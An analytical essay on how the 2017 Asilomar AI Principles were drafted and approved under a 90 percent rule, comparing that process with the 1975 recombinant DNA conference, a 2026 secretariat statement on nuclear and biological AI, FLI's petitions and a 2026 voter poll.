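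Signatories drew very different conclusions from principle 21. Roman Yampolskiy told Conn that even a small probability of extinction becomes very large when multiplied by everyone it affects, and that nothing could be more important than avoiding it. Bart Selman told Conn that the risk was certainly above zero and deserved serious attention, though only from part of the research community. Dan Weld told the Future of Life Institute that he was "happy to endorse" the principle but didn't think people should spend much time on existential risk.

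### Uncertainty in place of fact

Principle 19, Capability Caution, begins "There being no consensus" and discourages strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. It makes no claim about what AI will be able to do, and a 90 percent rule favours this kind of sentence.

| Voters' view | Number | "Superhuman AI is possible" | "Superhuman AI should not be ruled out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure that it is possible | 60 | Support | Support |
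| Undecided | 35 | Do not support | Support |
| Sure that it is impossible | 5 | Do not support | Do not support |
| Total support | | 60 | 95 |

Only the statement about ruling things out makes the list. Now suppose that 20 voters are sure superhuman AI is possible, 75 are undecided and 5 are sure it is impossible. Support for the factual claim falls from 60 to 20, but the statement about ruling things out still gets 95. The published list would be the same in both cases, so readers could not tell whether 60 voters or only 20 were sure that superhuman AI is possible.

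The surviving statement represents the group accurately, because the voters disagree. But it doesn't convey the strength of the majority view, which FLI could have preserved by publishing the support for both statements.

Weld said that "a number of people" at Asilomar held something like the stronger claim, that general superhuman AI was an immediate danger. The remark is in his full interview, but the Future of Life Institute cut it from the excerpt it published with its account of the process. Nobody has reported a candidate principle that made the claim, so the example shows how the rule could have worked, not what happened to principle 19.

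Weld agreed with principle 19, but the implication that superhuman AI was close bothered him because he thought job losses and terrorists with AI were more urgent. The wording gives him some support. If there is no consensus, people should be as wary of assuming that AI will surpass humans as of assuming that it can't, and Selman read the principle that way. But the principle covers only assumptions about upper limits, so it doesn't discourage anyone from being certain that superhuman AI will arrive within ten years.

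Other signatories accepted the same sentence for other reasons. Yampolskiy took it as a reason for safety researchers to prepare for the worst by assuming that AI will become "maximally capable". Guruduth Banavar, a vice president at IBM Research, took it as a reason not to hold AI back, and said in *Guruduth Banavar Interview* (Conn, 2017) that he did not want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be". Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford, was closer to Yampolskiy. He said in *Stefano Ermon Interview* (Conn, 2017) that predictions were so difficult that it was "better to play it safe".

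The word "could" has a similar effect in principle 20, which says advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth". Several supporters would have gone further. Yampolskiy expected human-level AI to be the most important event in human history, and Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer who spoke on the ethics panel, thought AI would create profound change "even before it is 'advanced'". Anyone who believes that AI will change the world can also accept that it could, so the wording kept these supporters while also winning over doubters.

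### Principle 18 and the 2015 letter

The closest thing to a stronger earlier text is the open letter on autonomous weapons that FLI published in July 2015. Its signatories opposed an arms race in these weapons and proposed preventing one by banning offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They defined autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention, excluding remotely piloted drones whose targets people choose.

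Principle 18 reads, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It keeps the letter's aim but leaves out the ban and the definition, which makes it harder to say who has broken it. Weld complained that the principle had no "operational form", because a race takes at least two parties and each can blame the other. A country might say that it was only making its weapons more accurate and that there would be no race if its rival relaxed. A ban avoids this problem because a single country can break it by building a prohibited weapon.

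The missing definition also matters. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the letter, told Conn that he had learned at the conference how militaries played with words to obscure their use of AI in weapons. Toby Walsh told Conn that an arms race was already under way. If he was right, even the word "avoided" was out of date.

Principle 18 is broader than the ban in one respect. The ban would have covered only offensive weapons, while the principle also covers a race in defensive ones. But the principle would not apply if one country built autonomous weapons without a rival, because there would be no arms race.

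The comparison doesn't prove that the attendees turned a ban into a wish. People signed the letter because they wanted a ban, and nobody counted those who read it and declined, so the signatures don't show what share of any group supported one. A list of 23 short principles also has less room for definitions and remedies than a letter on one subject. There is no evidence that a ban was on FLI's list at any stage. The organisers could have written the mild sentence themselves before any attendee saw it, perhaps because the letter had already made the case for a ban. Diplomats were also taking up the question. Lin mentioned that in December 2016, a month before the conference, the United Nations had formally agreed to hold meetings on whether to regulate such weapons.

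Someone may still have proposed a ban at Asilomar. Conn lists among the participants Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, and Heather Roff and Peter Asaro, whose work on killer robots Lin praised. If their tables sent a ban to the final poll as a competing version of principle 18, it could have failed only because voters doubted it could be enforced. Susan Schneider, who was not at the conference, told Conn that global bans are difficult to enforce and that the US government would probably not support one. A voter who agreed with her could easily have accepted principle 18 and rejected a ban.

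FLI kept pursuing the stronger aim after the conference. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York at which ministers and UN officials called on states to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons that November.

### The changes that interviewees wanted

Weld told FLI that he had "concerns about the wording of many of the principles", and Bengio said he had signed even though he did not agree with all the wordings. Both thought the message mattered more. Dragan signed too, but she said some principles "seemed great on the surface" and worried about turning them into policies. She compared writing a law to writing down a robot's goals, since in both cases the writer can't imagine every situation.

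At least six of the fifteen people whom FLI interviewed went further and wanted to change the text of a particular principle.

| Interviewee | Principle | Change | Effect on the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Havens | 6, Safety | Delete "applicable and feasible" | Stronger |
| Walsh | 10, Value Alignment | Delete "highly" before "autonomous" | Stronger |
| Rossi | 10, Value Alignment | Include systems that work closely with people | Stronger |
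| Bengio | 10, Value Alignment | Replace "assured" with a promise to do one's best | Weaker |
| Banavar | 15, Shared Prosperity | Make prosperity "available as an opportunity" | Weaker |
| Craw | 1, Research Goal | Put the beneficial goal first | Clearer |

Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher who had helped organise the conference, told Conn (2017), in *Francesca Rossi Interview*, that she would be "even more general" about value alignment. She wanted the principle to include systems that advise a person who makes the final decision, because a doctor, for example, needs to know that the system shares the user's values. Her version would have placed a duty on far more developers, including her own employer. Walsh had a similar reason for removing "highly". He argued that value alignment was already a problem, citing sentencing software that discriminated against black people.

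Havens and Craw are not on Conn's list of participants. Of the other four, Walsh and Rossi wanted a stronger text and Bengio and Banavar wanted a weaker one. FLI could have produced this split by compromising between the two camps, or by writing a moderate first draft that nobody changed, since some readers of any moderate text want more and others want less. The interviews do show that some attendees would have preferred weaker wording than the published text, which kept "assured" and "shared". They also show that people signed principles they would have reworded. If people also voted for wordings they would have changed, the final poll measured which wordings they could accept rather than which they preferred.

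### The case for vague principles

FLI's organisers did not regard vagueness as a failure. One of them, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, said of principle 1, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways." He told Gizmodo that he wanted developers to think about the effects of their tools and not only about making them "better, stronger, and faster". Greene also thought the principle had some content, because it ruled out the excuse that researchers only make tools and others decide how to use them.

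Greene defended loose wording in general. He thought a good principle signals two or more things that people have to balance, so it must leave room for interpretation. Schneider made a related point about the "widely shared ethical ideals" in principle 23, which Havens wanted to replace with established human rights. She said that if you add too much content, "you're never going to get shared ideals". Walsh even thought some of the principles were too specific. He preferred a few general ones, like those in the US Constitution, because they would be more likely to still apply in 50 or 200 years.

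These arguments support vague wording in two situations. The first is when people from different fields are trying to reach an initial agreement. Lin described AI as a patchwork of programmers, engineers, roboticists and data scientists with no common professional identity, and the conference added economists, lawyers and philosophers. People with so little shared vocabulary may need to agree on loose wording before they can write anything precise. Rossi was struck by how much such different people agreed on, and thought the same exercise would have been impossible in Puerto Rico two years earlier. The second situation is when the drafters expect to learn more, so details written now would soon be wrong.

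In both situations, the sentence still has to rule something out. Principle 16, Human Control, comes close to failing this test. Greene, who liked its spirit, said it was "not clear what it would mean to violate that rule", because people build every AI system and so in some sense delegate every decision it makes.

Vagueness does harm when two people who support a sentence would want opposite actions in the same case, and others cite their support as agreement about that case. Principle 15, Shared Prosperity, shows both the benefit and the harm of vagueness. It states that the prosperity AI creates "should be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity".

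The loose wording helped to establish a minimum. Ermon took the principle to mean that AI should not benefit only "a small fraction of the world's population, or just a few large corporations". Someone who thinks the owners of AI may keep everything it earns cannot honestly accept that, so accepting the principle rules out a real position. It still had the support of both a vice president of IBM and Bengio, who called himself "a very progressive person". The economists at the conference disagreed about remedies, so a more detailed principle would have been less likely to gain agreement.

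But the same wording hides a disagreement about what sharing means. For Bengio, dignity and justice "mean wealth is redistributed". Banavar wanted to promise only an opportunity, and Rossi connected the principle with IBM's work on education and retraining. A tax on AI companies to pay people whose jobs have disappeared would carry out the principle as Bengio understood it, but on Banavar's wording a government could do enough by offering everyone a chance to train for new work. The final poll did not test which of these readings people supported, so the 90 percent support for principle 15 would not show agreement with a government that wanted the tax or a company that thought training was enough.

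The Future of Life Institute could have dealt with this by adding detail later. Several of its follow-up posts had questions as titles, such as "Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?" and "How Smart Can AI Get?" One is about AI and income inequality, but principle 15 still has the wording that Bengio and Banavar both signed.

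## Whose agreement was it, and how have others settled such lists?

The 90 percent rule measured support among people the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had invited, so the organisers influenced the result by choosing the guests as well as by setting the threshold. If 128 of 140 voters supported a principle, for example, it would pass with 91.4 percent. If FLI had invited three more people and all three had objected, support would have been 89.5 percent and the principle would have failed. Without the vote counts, nobody can tell how many of the 23 principles came that close to failing.

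### Who was in the room

The Future of Life Institute says it holds conferences because it believes experts "from across the globe" can improve common understanding. But Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that the 2017 attendees were "mostly Americans and Europeans", some of them well connected in their governments. The attendees realised that they had no comparable contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia, and Alexander asked readers who did to get in touch.

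This gap matters more for some principles than for others. Americans and Europeans can decide among themselves that people should control their own data. But principle 5 is that teams in a race should not cut corners on safety, and principle 18 is that an arms race in autonomous weapons should be avoided. For these, 90 percent support on one side is weak evidence that the other side would hold back. Alexander likewise wrote that if two teams are equally close to superintelligence and the first to finish gains a huge advantage, both will probably skip the safety tests.

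According to Gizmodo, the attendees included engineers, programmers, roboticists, physicists, economists, philosophers, ethicists and legal scholars. FLI published their names but no count by profession. Under the 90 percent rule, any profession with more than a tenth of the voters could have blocked a principle without help. If all 156 people on the conference's list voted, sixteen votes would have been enough. There were surely enough AI researchers to do this, but there may not have been enough lawyers or philosophers, although many of the principles deal with rights and values.

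The people who accept an invitation to an AI conference may also differ from others in their field. Most of the economists at Asilomar thought automation was already eliminating jobs, but a friend warned Alexander that they might be a biased sample. He looked up a standing panel of economists who regularly answer policy questions. Its members leaned the same way but were more uncertain. This is the only known case of an attendee checking an opinion at the conference against people outside it.

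FLI invited some people who did not already agree with it. Alexander noticed many AI researchers at the conference who had publicly doubted the importance of superintelligence. Their presence makes the support for the longer-term principles more impressive, unless the mild wording explains that support. But he also thought the conference had made everyone believe that everyone valued research on aligning AI with human goals, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". Attendees voted after two days in that atmosphere, so some doubters may have supported a principle partly because they thought they were alone.

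### Can invited experts speak for the public?

Several of the principles make claims on behalf of everyone. Principle 15 promises prosperity to "all of humanity", and principle 23 reserves superintelligence for the benefit of all. Gwendolyn Blue and Mél Hogan, writing in the *Journal of Digital Social Research*, object that a small and privileged group decided what that benefit meant. In *Getting democracy wrong* they make three charges:

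- that the process promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority now;
- that it gave the public no chance to shape the agenda;
- that it strengthened industry's control over the governance of AI.

Some of their details are wrong. They put attendance at over 1,000, but the conference programme has 156 names. They include Meredith Whittaker among the critical scholars missing from the conference, but the programme lists her as a participant. They also claim that nobody there represented the groups that AI already harms, although Kate Crawford was one of the speakers.

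The second charge holds despite these errors. Even with a larger guest list, FLI would still have chosen the guests, and the public could comment only on the finished text. The first charge is harder to support. Five of the 23 principles concern the longer term, and most of the others cover subjects such as privacy, courts, weapons and the sharing of wealth.

Blue and Hogan describe a workshop that FLI could have learned from. In 2000, many of the organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA returned to discuss whether its model still worked. The participants concluded that it did not, because opinion on biotechnology had become polarised and commercial interests had undermined the case for letting scientists govern themselves. They recommended bringing in people beyond the scientists and developers. FLI partly did so by inviting lawyers, economists and philosophers, but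 they were still experts picked by the organisers.

Andrew Maynard, who attended the 2017 conference, made the same complaint within weeks of it. He and his co-author Jack Stilgoe called the principles "a comforting affirmation that AI should be 'for the people'", and in their title they asked for "messy, democratic discussions" about the future of AI. Someone could accept every principle on the list and still share their objection, because a text can benefit people who had no part in writing it. The 90 percent rule, which removes whatever a minority disputes, is close to the opposite of a messy discussion.

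Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped organise the conference, gave Gizmodo what amounts to FLI's reply, though he was not answering these critics. He said FLI hoped to involve "a very diverse set of stakeholders" and also to ground the process in the knowledge of developers who understand what AI systems can do and where they may be going.

That is a good argument for some principles. Only people who know how AI systems work can judge whether verification is feasible, as principle 6 requires, or whether engineers can find out why a system caused harm. It is a weak argument for principles about who should share in wealth or which decisions people should keep for themselves, because knowledge of machine learning does not help much in answering questions about values. Patrick Lin made a similar distinction when he told Gizmodo that technologists were "understandably" uncomfortable with the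 question of which values AI should follow.

Aguirre's description of the field also weakens the case for relying on developers. He told Gizmodo that most of the real advances so far had come from "powerhouses" such as Google, IBM and Facebook. Paul Berg, who chaired the 1975 conference, wrote in 2008 that scientists from publicly funded institutions should work out regulation with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated the research. By Aguirre's account, corporate scientists were already close to dominating AI research before FLI sent its invitations.

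The aftermath of the 1975 Asilomar conference suggests that lay people can handle technical rules. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, describes how Cambridge, Massachusetts, appointed a review board of seven citizens from different parts of the city, a doctor and the health commissioner. The board led extensive public hearings in 1977. The city then passed an ordinance allowing the research to continue, with extra containment in new laboratories and health monitoring. The members could build on federal guidelines scientists had already written, so Cambridge is evidence only for combining lay judgement with expertise.

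Six months after FLI's meeting, David Baltimore, another organiser of the 1975 conference, gave a lecture on what that conference could teach biologists. In *Asilomar* (Baltimore, 2017), he argued that questions about embryos and gene alteration are religious, ethical and moral. He said they are "not scientists' questions uniquely" and that answering them needs more public involvement, "even though that is hard to arrange".

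### A show of hands in 1975

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. Biologists had voluntarily stopped some experiments with it in 1974, and they met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether and how to resume. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, with 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press.

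The organisers chose the voters here too. According to Peterson, Berg collected recommendations from the other organisers and the chairs of the working groups, then sent them a list of about 150 scientists for comment. The organisers invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists. He could not come and suggested a postdoctoral researcher from the group, but the organisers declined because they wanted senior scientists, not representatives of organisations.

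Science for the People sent an open letter saying that scientists must not make such decisions without public participation. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) a few months after the meeting, reconstructed it from its records in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). He reports that participants received the letter on the third day and never formally discussed it.

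Three working groups had written papers on different types of experiment before or during the meeting. On the last night, the five organisers drafted a provisional statement, and each participant had a copy the next morning. The session began at 8:30 and had to end by noon. Someone asked whether they would vote on each paragraph, and Berg said he preferred a more informal way to find consensus. Peterson explains that the organisers were wary of voting while they were unsure of the result.

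Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, pressed for a decision. He asked for reactions to the single statement that work should proceed with appropriate safeguards and that the pause was over. Participants raised their hands, and Berg recorded an overwhelming consensus. For the rest of the morning, participants proposed amendments from the floor and Berg took polls where they seemed useful, though on one section he simply declared general agreement. A member of one working group shouted that its careful statement had "been prostituted". The organisers' own report describes a more orderly process, in which participants debated each section and voted by hand on the amended propositions.

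When the lunch bell rang, Berg asked for a vote on the whole provisional statement. Stanley Cohen, whose work had helped make recombinant DNA possible, protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. About four or five people voted against it. Fredrickson names five, including Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. If all 134 participants who were not journalists voted, five opponents would be less than 4 percent. But neither account gives the number of votes in favour, so the level of support is as uncertain as it is for the 2017 principles.

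After the vote, the organisers also redrafted the statement to reflect the ballots and the discussion, taking account of written comments that arrived after the meeting. They left out a section that the participants had not discussed. The National Academy of Sciences approved the text on 20 May, and it appeared in June. FLI's procedure was better in this respect, because its final poll was on specific wordings and FLI mentions no later changes. But the 1975 participants voted on the statement as a whole, which FLI never asked its attendees to do.

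Dissent was better documented in 1975. All but one member of the working group on viruses signed its report, and the second page was a minority report by Andrew Lewis. He wanted stricter conditions, including safer vectors (the carriers that bring foreign DNA into a cell) before any work with DNA from animal viruses. A day later, the group issued an amended report that endorsed biological as well as physical containment, and all eight signatories agreed to it. Lewis could change the majority's text because the others had his written objection while they could still act on it.

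The organisers also kept seven reels of audio tape. They had promised that the recordings would serve only as an archive and proposed that nobody copy or distribute them. This protected speakers at the time while preserving a verbatim record. FLI has not mentioned any recording of the 2017 breakout groups.

The two meetings differed most in scope. Baltimore recalled that the 1975 participants left human gene alteration and biological warfare for the future, and he summed up the agenda as "Science ruled". The narrower scope made it easier to agree without vague language, but it excluded what many critics most wanted to discuss. FLI put nearly everything on the agenda and reached agreement by using broader wording.

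### A text by the secretariat in 2026

*The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) presents seven principles from a conference at the same site on 8 and 9 April 2026. More than 100 experts from universities, research institutions, government, civil society and the AI industry took part in the deliberations. In the opening sentence, the secretariat says it adopts the principles on the basis of those deliberations. The document doesn't mention a vote or a threshold, or list people who endorse it.

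This is a more modest claim than FLI's. The secretariat took responsibility for the text and cited the experts as a source of ideas, so nobody can claim that a given percentage of them supported any sentence. But readers cannot tell whether 40 or 95 of the experts agreed with a principle.

Some of the wording is firmer than anything on the 2017 list. Under the second principle, AI systems "must not initiate, authorize, or otherwise cause the use of nuclear weapons", and civilian and military authorities must be able to audit the data and logic of any AI system that supports decisions about using them. In the fourth, the secretariat calls AI companies "geopolitical actors" and wants developers to assess new capabilities before release and to support stronger oversight as the risks grow. Principle 16 on the 2017 list has people choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions and doesn't prohibit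 delegating any particular one.

The text may be precise partly because a secretariat doesn't need to win over the last tenth of the participants. But the subject was also narrower, the experts knew more about what AI could do than anyone did in 2017, and few people would defend letting a machine start a nuclear war. Drafting by a secretariat also doesn't guarantee precision, and some of the text's phrases are vague enough to be easy to accept. Monitoring should be "responsible and ethical", and governance must strengthen "strategic stability", a term on which nuclear powers have long disagreed.

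Berke and colleagues describe the principles as the first statement of a continuing process, open to refinement. Experts who objected in April therefore have a reason to return, whereas the 2017 Asilomar list had no procedure for changing a principle.

### A sentence to sign or ignore

FLI returned to open letters for its later statements on advanced AI. In March 2023 it called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. That letter had over 30,000 signatures by 2024, according to Blue and Hogan. FLI's one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence (2025) calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It had 106,385 signatories by April 2026, compared with 5,720 for the 2017 principles by the higher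 of FLI's two totals.

In a petition, the drafter decides what the text demands, and each reader decides whether to sign. No set share of any group has to agree, so a petition can demand an outright ban on a technology, which would rarely survive a poll in which a tenth of the voters have a veto. The signature count doesn't show how many people read the statement and rejected it, so a hundred thousand signatures could mean that nine in ten readers signed or one in a thousand.

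The statement also makes lifting the prohibition depend on broad scientific consensus and public support, without specifying which scientists count, how many of them must agree, or who measures the public's support. It leaves those questions to whoever would have to lift the ban. In 2017, FLI answered similar questions, at least in part, by choosing whom to invite and setting how many attendees had to agree.

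### Asking a sample of voters

The voter poll of February 2026 is one measure of public support. The opening pages of the results don't name a client or polling company, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) probably commissioned the poll, since two of the questions reuse FLI's wording. One repeats most of Asilomar principle 16, including "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and another is nearly the same as the Statement on Superintelligence.

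Among respondents who voted for president in 2024, 48 percent chose Kamala Harris and 50 percent chose Donald Trump, a political balance that no one has claimed for the guests at Asilomar. But the sample was entirely American, so it left out people in China and Russia, as the Asilomar meeting had in 2017.

Respondents first chose between six pairs of opposing statements. In one pair, the first statement was that AI must not create monopolies, that many people should share its benefits, and that the public should guide big decisions about its role. The second was that top AI will concentrate because it takes so much money and computing power, and that policy should not punish size. Respondents preferred the first by 69 percent to 16, with 15 percent unsure. The first statement included public participation, which the 2017 list lacks, but combined it with two other demands, so the poll does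 not show how many people would support participation by itself.

Respondents then rated individual principles on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with "not sure" in the middle. The table shows the first five, and its last column excludes people who were not sure.

| Principle in the poll | Agree | Not sure | Disagree | Agree, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
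| Humanity stays in control and chooses what to delegate | 83% | 14% | 4% | 95% |
| People can understand, guide, limit and override AI | 85% | 13% | 2% | 98% |
| No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | 69% | 24% | 9% | 88% |
| Operators can promptly shut down powerful AI | 83% | 14% | 3% | 97% |
| No design for self-replication, self-improvement, resisting shutdown or control of weapons of mass destruction | 76% | 18% | 6% | 93% |

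None of the five would have passed a 90 percent rule that counted everyone who answered. If uncertain people were left out, four would have passed and the prohibition on superintelligence would have narrowly failed. The results at Asilomar may also have depended on whether uncertain people were counted.

The first row gives the closest comparison between the two groups because its core wording matches principle 16. At least 90 percent of the participants supported that principle at Asilomar, compared with 83 percent of the voters. Only 4 percent of the voters disagreed, so the gap comes mostly from undecided voters. This is some evidence that the public would not reject the invited experts' conclusion. But it covers only one of the 23 principles, and the poll's version adds an opening claim that humanity must remain in control of AI.

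The poll probably overstates support for the principles somewhat. People tend to agree with statements that an interviewer puts to them one at a time, and these respondents had already read six arguments for caution, the first of them about human control. Each argument came with a counterargument, which should have reduced the effect. Respondents could also react only to the subjects that the question writers had chosen, so a poll can meet the critics' demand for public opinion but not their demand that the public help set the agenda.

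### The procedures compared

| Procedure | Who drafted the text | Who decided | Threshold | What became of dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | FLI, then breakout groups of invited attendees | All attendees, in the final poll | 90% for each version of each principle | No record of failed versions or vote counts |
| Recombinant DNA statement, 1975 | Working groups, then five organisers | Invited participants, by show of hands | None stated | Amendments from the floor, a minority report, and named opponents |
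| Nuclear and biological principles, 2026 | The secretariat, after deliberations with experts | The secretariat | None stated | No record in the published text |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | FLI, as publisher | Each reader, by signing or not | None | People who disagree simply do not sign |
| Voter poll, February 2026 | The poll's sponsor, probably FLI | Nobody, since the poll only measured opinion | None | Published percentages for disagreement and doubt |

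### What would have happened to a contested principle

One can only infer how the other procedures would have treated a disputed principle in 2017. Suppose 100 attendees had considered a principle that outside inspectors should examine advanced AI systems before release, and that 75 supported it as written, 15 would accept only a weaker version, and 10 rejected inspection altogether. FLI's rule required 90 percent support, so the principle would have failed with 75 percent. A weaker version would have passed with exactly 90 percent, provided that a breakout group had written one before the poll and that everyone who supported the strong version also accepted it.

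The participants in 1975 would probably have found that weaker version during the final session. They reached a similar compromise on the most dangerous experiments. Peterson reports that one working group wanted to ban some of them and the other two had proposed no ban. The participants settled on recommending that certain experiments wait, because even the best containment then available was not good enough. For AI, someone might have proposed inspecting only the most capable systems, and whoever chaired in Berg's place would have asked for a show of hands. An employee of a company that opposed inspection would have had to vote in front of colleagues and competitors, so support and opposition might both have differed from those in a private poll.

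A secretariat like the one in 2026 could have published the strong version, the weak one or neither. The organisers would have decided mainly on their own opinion, with the 75 supporters as one consideration. The 2026 document includes a related but milder call for developers to assess capabilities before release, and AI companies had people in those discussions. That suggests industry objections would not have kept this principle out, though it is unknown whether anyone from industry objected in April 2026. A secretariat could also have left out a popular principle, even one that 95% of people supported.

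If the inspection principle had been published as a statement for people to sign, it would have kept its strong wording. The 75 supporters could have signed on the first day and thousands of outsiders later, but the statement would not have recorded the other 25 attendees. There is a partial precedent in FLI's work on autonomous weapons, since FLI demanded a ban in its 2015 open letter but not in its 2017 list. An inspection letter would have shown that many people wanted inspectors, but critics could fairly have replied that nobody knew how many people did not want them.

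A poll would have changed the principle least. FLI would have published the strong wording with its 75 percent support and counted the ten people who rejected inspection as opposed. The other fifteen would have been counted as opposed or unsure, depending on the poll's form. A poll of voters instead of attendees could have given a quite different figure, perhaps a higher one, since voters in 2026 strongly favoured being able to override AI and shut it down. In either case, someone would still have had to decide whether the support was enough to put the principle on the list.
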